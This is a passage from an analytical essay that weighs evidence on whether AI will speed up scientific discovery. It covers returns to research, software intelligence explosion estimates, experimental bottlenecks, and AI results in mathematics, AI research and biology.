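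Measurements suggest that language models often repeat themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), the computer scientists Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model produce 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5 per cent, were left. Human reviewers still rated the model's ideas as more novel on average than those of human specialists, so the problem was repetition rather than poor quality.

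For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked many models open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times per model with settings that encourage variety. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Models from different companies also gave similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were either a river or a weaver.

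Both groups tested models that companies have since replaced, and neither measured similarity in finished research. Two proofs can look alike but differ in a crucial step. Companies can also make instances less alike by giving them different instructions, data and roles. Still, the resemblance between different companies' models suggests that mixing them would increase variety less than one might hope.

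Instances that work together also have to coordinate. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) points out that a group of AI agents can do better than any of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources. It cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. The case is good evidence that thousands of instances can cooperate on one problem, but estimating λ from it would require knowing how long 1,000 agents would have taken.

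### Better researchers as well as more of them

Accelerationists have a strong reply, which is that AI research also improves the researchers. A company that makes a discovery about AI can use it to build a better model and replace every instance of the old one, whereas a university that makes a discovery in chemistry still has the same chemists.

Cunningham's team represents this by multiplying the amount of AI labour by a power of its capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They cite estimates that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more instances. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so one instance of Opus 4.8 would be worth between 11 and 120 instances of 3.7 Sonnet. The range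 is wide because the estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks, but even the low end is a large effect that a simple count of instances omits.

Better researchers could make progress speed itself up. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, on a fixed stock of chips. If A is the efficiency of the software, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many instances, so S doubles too. The idea production function then becomes:

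growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as A rises, without anyone adding chips or people. Economists often write this condition for self-sustaining acceleration as λ/β > 1. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine one AI system that writes one paper a month, and suppose that two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two systems write the next three papers in a month and a half. Each later doubling is faster still, and all of them would in theory happen within eight months of the start. If each doubling instead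 needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to a return of 1.

### Two estimates of the feedback

The return to research varies widely between fields. In the table, the figures for the US economy and for chips follow from Bloom and his co-authors' results, assuming λ = 1. The others are Epoch AI's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them.

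| Field | Return to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Transistors per chip | 5 |

Ideas have become harder to find in all these fields, yet the return is above 1 in most of them, so Bloom's finding doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in AI software. The individual estimates are uncertain, though. The one for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

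Forethought's paper gives most weight to image recognition, and raises the figure because it leaves out some improvements, such as better ways of using a model after training. This gives a return of 1 to 4, which the paper then reduces to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and a fixed supply would slow progress. The paper concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates AI research, the hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it. That modest wording is appropriate, because the final range depends heavily on guesses about how much the omitted improvements and the fixed chip supply matter.

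Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the research. They use a return to research of 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have roughly tripled each year. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the capabilities index by about 6.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort about 2.7 times, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

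Cunningham's team estimates the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Studies in early 2025 did not show that AI made software engineers more productive. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic said in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points of improvement between those dates works out at 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. The team also thinks that the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

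The feedback appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their figures "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

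Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how much automation each team assumes. Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI can do everything an AI researcher does, so every gain in efficiency becomes a gain in research effort. In Cunningham's calculation AI does only part of the work, so much of each gain doesn't add to research effort. Combined with the estimates above of what a point on the index is worth, his team's model suggests that the feedback could sustain itself only if running AI researchers made up at least half of a company's research spending. AI companies don't publish that share.

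The teams also disagree about the return to research itself, and small changes in that figure reverse the conclusion. Cunningham's team uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also lists a tenfold estimate. If the tenfold figure is right, the return rises to about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they observe. If the figure is 2.5, one of the lower estimates they list for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The present evidence is too weak to show with confidence whether AI research is above the threshold.

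Running more instances of an AI system may not make AI progress self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements build on one another once the first effect exceeds the second. In his basic model, more researchers, money or chips speed up progress without bringing it closer to that threshold, so a company could make very fast progress that depends entirely on continued spending. He also finds that several laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold together even if none of them would do so alone.

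### Thorstad's objection

AI research may not stay on the side of the threshold it is on today. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that any increase in designers' intelligence brings a proportional increase in their skill at building intelligent systems. That claim is premise 2 applied to the quality of minds rather than their number.

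Chalmers supports the claim by comparing Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, with an average person. He says the difference in ability between them was small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Growth at one moment is poor evidence that it will continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, so general intelligence and design ability are not the same.

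Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems, not the researchers. Even a mild increase in difficulty becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds. Thorstad also expects shortages of other inputs and the laws of physics to slow growth eventually.

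Thorstad's other argument is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially. They now have a candidate in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It has grown roughly exponentially for several years. But computing power for training has also grown four- or fivefold a year, so exponential inputs are producing exponential results, which is still short of growth that speeds itself up.

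The objection works well against the claim that acceleration will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. That claim requires evidence that the return to research will stay above 1 throughout, and estimates from the recent past can't provide it. Forethought itself expects the return to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, though it sees no reason why those limits should be close to human ability.

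The objection is weaker against a short burst of progress, which may be all an accelerationist needs. Burtsev shows that improvements can build on one another for a time, then stop as the remaining problems get harder. In one of Forethought's examples the return is 0.7, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, AI software still becomes about 30 times better within a year.

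## What discovery needs besides intelligence

The idea production function includes researchers and existing knowledge, but not laboratories, telescopes or patients. This omission matters little when economists study the past, because universities and companies have usually bought equipment for the researchers they hired. But a company can start a million AI instances without adding any laboratory equipment. When intelligence is plentiful, another input can become the bottleneck that limits the pace of discovery.

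Amodei compares discovery to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, recruiting more pilots achieves little. He names five factors that could hold back discovery in the same way once intelligence is abundant.

### Five limiting factors

Experiments often take time that faster thinking can't shorten. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows tumour growth in mice may have to wait months, and an AI that thinks 100 times faster would have to wait just as long. Many experiments also build on the results of earlier ones, so the waits add up. Amodei concludes that a large project, such as curing a cancer, may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

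Sometimes the data needed for a discovery don't exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other systems are too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, in which three objects, such as stars, move under one another's gravity. In a chaotic system like this, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a useful forecast by only about ten days.

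People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight work, but Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have greatly reduced their effect. He also says regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about two months instead of nine. An AI that ignored laws and people's safety might work faster, but Amodei treats that as a danger and leaves it out of his forecast.

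Physical laws are the strictest limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so a robot on Mars must wait at least six minutes for a reply from Earth, no matter how quickly someone there thinks of one. Physical laws also limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a calculation can use, which restricts how many AI instances can run on a given supply of chips and electricity.

### Ways round a bottleneck

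Amodei expects most of these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less later, although physical laws will always constrain it. An AI system can't make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a test on cultured cells that replaces the mouse. It could also help design the bigger accelerator, or help governments simplify clinical trials.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need a large study to tell the benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. If AI found much better drugs, trials could therefore become smaller and quicker without any change in the law. They would still have to run long enough to detect delayed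 harms and include enough people to detect rare ones.

This is why Amodei expects up to a century of biological progress in five to ten years but not in one. Suppose a new treatment needs three six-month rounds of experiments and then a year of trials, so that it takes two and a half years however clever its designers are. Scientists could develop hundreds of such treatments at the same time, and a decade is long enough for four generations of them, each building on the last, but a year is too short for even one. To fit a century of progress into a year, animal experiments and new laboratory equipment would have to work at the first attempt, which they rarely do.

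Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments are unavoidable, so Amodei's limit rests on judgement. An accurate computer simulation of a human cell could replace some experiments. But building it would require a great deal of data from real cells, so scientists would have to do much of the slow work first.

### When only part of a project speeds up

A project that lasts 60 months might involve 48 months of thinking, which here includes reading, planning and analysis, and 12 months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those 48 months shrink to about two weeks. The experiments still take 12 months, so the whole project takes about 12.5 months and is 4.8 times faster. Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used a version of it to work out the benefit of adding processors to a computer:

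overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent thinking, and s is the number of times faster the thinking becomes. If f is 0.8, the project can never become more than 5 times faster, because the experiments still take a fifth of the original time. If f is 0.5, making thinking 100 times faster makes the project 1.98 times faster, and the limit is 2. For the same increase in thinking speed to make a project ten times faster, f would have to be about 0.91.

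Once thinking is this fast, speeding it up further would save at most another two weeks on the 60-month project. If an AI system instead chose better experiments and cut the time they took from 12 months to 6, the project would take about 6.5 months, making it more than nine times faster than it was originally. Amodei's forecast therefore depends more on his hope that AI will find ways around the slow steps than on how fast the instances think.

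Parallel work increases the number of results but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. If 100 teams, each with a laboratory, start independent projects of this kind at the same time, they will all finish in about 12.5 months. But if every project needs the result of the one before, the hundredth will finish after 104 years. That is much less than the 500 years it would take without AI, but still longer than most people live.

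Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by trying every combination at once. Suppose a treatment has three stages with ten options at each, and the best option at one stage depends on the earlier choices. A laboratory working in order runs ten experiments at each stage and picks the best option before moving on, which takes 30 experiments in three rounds. To finish in a single round, it would have to test all 1,000 combinations. Each further stage would multiply that number by ten, so a laboratory would soon run out of space, staff and money.

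### The scarcest input

Economists describe the same problem in terms of how easily one input can replace another. In the strictest case, as with planes and pilots, output depends only on whichever input is scarcer:

output = the smaller of thinking and experiments

If the two are in balance to begin with, a hundredfold increase in thinking adds nothing. Usually, though, one can partly replace the other. A chemist with more time to think can rule out bad compounds on paper and test fewer of them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for planes and pilots. The partial speed-up formula is the same as a standard economic formula with an elasticity of one half. The table gives the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking when nothing else changes.

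| Elasticity of substitution | Thinking is 80% of the work | Thinking is 50% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |

The gain has a ceiling in the first two rows, however much thinking becomes available, but not in the last. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. They argued that as machines take over more tasks, the essential tasks that remain hard to improve can determine the pace of growth.

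Solving one bottleneck often reveals another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from computer security. In the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software, according to the company. Engineers could not keep up, so fixing weaknesses replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

If experiments are the main thing that slows discovery with AI, fields that need few of them should gain the most from AI. Mathematics, AI research and biology are useful to compare because they depend on experiments to very different degrees.

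### Mathematics

Mathematicians can do most of their work without a laboratory, so mathematics should be one of the first fields to speed up. Epoch AI provides an independent measure, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tests AI systems on 68 of the unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist of the same surname) chose problems he considered both interesting and difficult. To pass, an AI system must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours and $300 worth of computing.

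In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because everything must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

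Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts. The model then solved five problems in all, but the total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. About eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. This is only a rough guide to the value of extra effort, because the additional attempts followed no fixed plan.

The successes were also concentrated in a few problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two on every attempt and another three on some attempts. It made 172 attempts on the remaining problems without solving any. If all 68 problems had been equally likely to be solved on any attempt, the successes would have been spread much more widely. A given model seems able to solve some problems but far from able to solve many others. Thousands of attempts might still solve a few more, since a handful of failures on a problem can't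 rule out a small chance of success.

A better model made a large difference within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and an unreleased OpenAI model had solved many of those 17. Its solutions were among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October with its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

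The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. OpenAI says that it gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven, which is a very high rate for unsolved problems but relies on OpenAI's own count.

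Checking the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released has taken longer than producing them. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

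Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's own repository, where only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge what the model can't yet do.

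Lean does not remove the need for human judgement, because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement someone has given it. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

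On 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, replies in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. If he is right, the proof could be logically correct and still show less than OpenAI claimed.

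The most famous of these results has been checked the most thoroughly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude's help, was 17 million lines of Lean. About a day later, the organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library said they had checked it with several independent programs and were fully confident in it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

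Alpöge's colleagues then used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking this version on 26 November. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he has also written 265 pages explaining the ideas behind the proof, but that several steps are still missing. Mathematicians had sought a proof for 167 years. Computers checked this one in about a day, but people will need much longer to understand it.

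Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts but couldn't make sense of the proof. The proof already counts as a discovery, even before people fully understand it. Mathematics has clearly sped up, and for many results the scarce resource is now the time of people who can read them.

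Mathematics also has the advantage that much of its raw material is already published. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of GPT-6 Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and it attributes such results to enormous patience in putting known pieces together rather than to a profound leap. Even if that is right, it supports Amodei's view that existing knowledge contains useful combinations that no one has noticed yet. In biology, however, someone would then have to test each combination.

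### AI research

AI researchers do their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they do need chips. Testing a small change to a program may take seconds, while testing a new way of training the largest models can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Anthropic reports very large gains on the quick experiments. It tests each new Claude model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

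Claude has also done well on a less predictable task. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor supervision and ideal training. The agents closed 97 per cent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

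The effect on AI research as a whole appears much smaller. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Anthropic used its own models to estimate the share, so the figures need independent confirmation.

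The partial speed-up formula shows that a large rise in the index is compatible with a modest rise in overall speed. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would be only about 1.35 times faster. Half the work would have to take no time for the pace to double. The real calculation is more complicated, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and the work it leads still takes time.

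Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. It also names chips and electricity as possible limits. The company still thinks acceleration is more likely to continue than to stall, partly because Claude is getting better at choosing what to do next.

### Low-hanging apples

A different explanation is that current agents can only make the easier discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. It picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree, while a person can pick at any height. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

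apples left = h × e^(−robot effort − human effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

Effort here means spending multiplied by the speed of picking. Suppose the robot works alone and can reach 60 per cent of the apples. It picks 52 per cent of all the apples with two units of effort and 59 per cent with four. No amount of effort will take it past 60 per cent. People still have to pick all the high apples, so the robot's early lead doesn't mean it can replace human pickers.

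In this model, a second run of an agent would add far less than the first, because the first would already have found most of the improvements the agent could find. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, loosely estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied program by as much as a professional could in between a week and a month. Progress would come in jumps, as each new AI model found improvements that earlier ones could not and soon exhausted them.

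The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving a small language model's training program. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by around 11 per cent. In a public competition to train a similar model quickly, people devised a new method called Muon that saved 21 per cent of the time, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each.

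Epoch's results on the Erdős problems follow the same pattern. Repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra solved only a few of the problems, and then a better model solved many more. If the apple-picking model is right, the number of instances matters less than how hard a problem they can solve, at least once there are enough of them to solve the easier ones. The apple-picking model doesn't predict how fast that ability will grow. Cunningham and Shetty wrote in April 2026, when AI had mostly solved the easier mathematical problems, which did not include the Riemann hypothesis.

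AI agents have done less well when the aim was open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are independent evidence that discovery takes more than skill at carrying out experiments.

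Better judgement could remove this difficulty, but it could not shorten an experiment on mice. The distinction matters for accelerationists. A more intelligent model will help if AI research is slow because today's models choose poor questions. But if the cause is a shortage of chips, it will help only by getting more out of the chips researchers already have. Cunningham and Shetty regard it as an open question how much scarce computing power matters.

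### Biology

Biologists have long complained that AI can analyse their data but can't improve it. Amodei answers that future AI will work as a biologist and invent new ways to measure what happens in a cell. This is a good answer, because such a system would try to produce better data. But laboratory robots or human assistants would still have to do the experiments.

Amodei's main evidence is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. It succeeded where decades of careful physical modelling had made limited progress. However, it was trained on protein shapes that laboratories had spent those same decades measuring and putting in a public database. AlphaFold shows what intelligence can achieve with plenty of good data, but few areas of biology have a comparable collection.

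A more recent case shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic was describing its own product and the group has its own claim to credit.

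How much time Claude saved is a separate question from who deserves the credit, and it depends on how long the Copenhagen group would have taken without Claude. If the group would have needed one more year, Claude shortened a five-year project to four, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If the group had been stuck and would never have finished, Claude made the discovery possible. In either case, by the group's account, years of human research came first.

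### Do fields with few experiments gain most?

So far the three fields fall roughly in the order that the bottleneck account suggests. The strongest evidence is the contrast between mathematics, where independent groups have confirmed a major result, and biology, where the main example is a disputed contribution. Within AI research, Cunningham and Shetty also expect agents to do better at improving prompts, where tests are cheap, than at improving the initial training of large models, where each test is slow and expensive. They call this a rough sketch, not a measurement.

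But mathematics also differs from biology in that a computer can check a proof. Companies can therefore reward correct answers automatically when they train models, and a model can more easily find its own mistakes. AI's faster progress in mathematics may owe as much to this easy checking as to the absence of experiments. Philosophy would help to separate the two explanations, because it needs few experiments but no computer program can check whether a philosophical argument is right. If AI made discoveries in philosophy as quickly as in mathematics, the bottleneck account would look much stronger.

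The choice of targets matters too. AI companies have put enormous effort into famous mathematical problems, whose solutions make impressive announcements. A company that spent as much on automated laboratories might see larger gains in biology. This should interest accelerationists who care most about medicine, because faster experiments could do more to bring a cure closer than running another million instances of an AI model.

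Biology has also had less time to show results. An AI system can find a proof in hours, but a drug designed with AI at the start of 2026 might still be in animal tests at the end of the year. Even if Amodei is right about the coming decade, few patients would have benefited yet.

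## Whether more research output becomes progress

Premise 3 is that discoveries become progress, but most of the evidence is about papers and computer code, which may contain no discovery. Even a real discovery may not improve anyone's life, or may take decades to do so.

### The production-progress paradox

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists publish far more than they used to without making faster progress. They call this the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed on the measures they consider. They compare efforts to speed up publication to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

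Much of the evidence for a slowdown comes from Nobel prizes, apart from the falling research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s through the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Matt Clancy found that, among the papers behind the prizes, the share less than 20 years old fell from about 90 per cent in 1970 to about 50 per cent by 2015.

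Clancy's result could instead be a sign of faster progress. The Nobel committees award only a few science prizes a year, however many discoveries scientists make. If more discoveries deserved a prize than before, each would wait longer for one, and the winning papers would be older. The survey is harder to explain this way, because committees that choose from a larger pool should find better winners.

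### Measuring breakthroughs by citations

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite work by Michael Park and colleagues on "disruptive" papers. The idea is that a breakthrough replaces earlier work, so later researchers cite it without citing the papers it built on. The usual score is:

disruption = (N − B)/(N + B + O)

A paper's disruption score is (N − B) / (N + B + O), where N is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and O is the number that cite only its references. If N is 30, B is 50 and O is 20, the score is −0.2. The maximum is 1. Park and his colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant, while their share of all papers has kept falling.

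Critics reply that the score may reflect changes in how scientists cite. A paper with 60 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 15, so longer reference lists lower the score even if the research is just as original. If the database is missing a paper's reference list, no later paper can count towards B, and the score comes out too high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that citation habits may have changed, and point out that AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning protein system, doesn't count as disruptive on this measure.

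They think progress has clearly slowed relative to the number of papers and researchers, but are less sure that it has slowed overall. This is somewhat reassuring for accelerationists, because a constant number of breakthroughs each year still adds up. But if 500 times as many papers bring no more breakthroughs, a company can't show that it is increasing discoveries just by producing more papers.

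### How AI could widen the gap

One mechanism Narayanan and Kapoor describe is competition for attention, since a scientist can read only so many papers a year. They quote research by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that when a field publishes a great deal, its members keep citing already famous papers and new ideas get lost. Universities make this worse by judging researchers on how much they publish, since nobody can tell until much later which work was important. The physicist Peter Higgs said that he would not have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. Because AI reduces the work of writing a paper, it makes this system easier to exploit.

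The argument from attention holds only if overproduction is a cause of the slowdown. If progress is slow because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, the extra papers are a side effect, and AI that writes more of them may do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think the shortage of easy discoveries explains at most part of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science. They also admit that researchers are far from agreeing on the cause.

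Misuse of AI tools is a more direct problem, because using one takes much less skill than noticing its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before chatbots. For example, a program trained to recognise a disease from scans may score well when tested on other scans of the same patients because it has learned to recognise the patients. Of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none produced a clinically useful tool.

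Reviewers rarely check the code behind a paper, and often they can't. Researchers had promised to share the data and code behind 1,800 biomedical papers, but did not do so for 93 per cent of them. AI can also help find errors, and the Black Spatula project already uses it to check published papers. Whether AI adds more errors than it removes depends partly on whether journals and funders pay for checking.

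The remaining mechanism is prediction without understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe accurately predicted how the planets move by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' orbits. Better predictions alone would not have led them to the simpler theory with the Sun at the centre. Keyon Vafa and colleagues similarly trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity, which also explains tides and falling objects.

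The importance of understanding depends on the purpose of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it matters less in weather forecasting or the search for new materials, where people mainly want a result that works. The same is true of many medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Understanding matters more when scientists want to build on a result or need to know when a prediction will fail.

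### What AI has done to papers

The best evidence on these mechanisms comes from two large studies. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, and checked its answers against experts' judgements. The model classified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI.

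One study found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. When papers were mapped so that those on similar subjects lay close together, samples of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

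The career figures partly reflect who chooses to use AI, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may take it up first. Hao and his colleagues found a similar advantage among scientists whose early careers looked alike, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause. The 4.63 per cent narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total, so science as a whole has not narrowed by that much. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their other work, science need not have narrowed at all. The result suggests that science could narrow if AI research displaced other research, but it comes mostly from older kinds of machine learning, not from chatbots.

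Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbot use in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They searched the abstracts for word patterns typical of a language model. Then they compared each author's output before and after the first such abstract with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. Authors who adopted AI produced about 36 per cent more papers in an archive used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences. The gain reached 89 per cent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write English as a second language.

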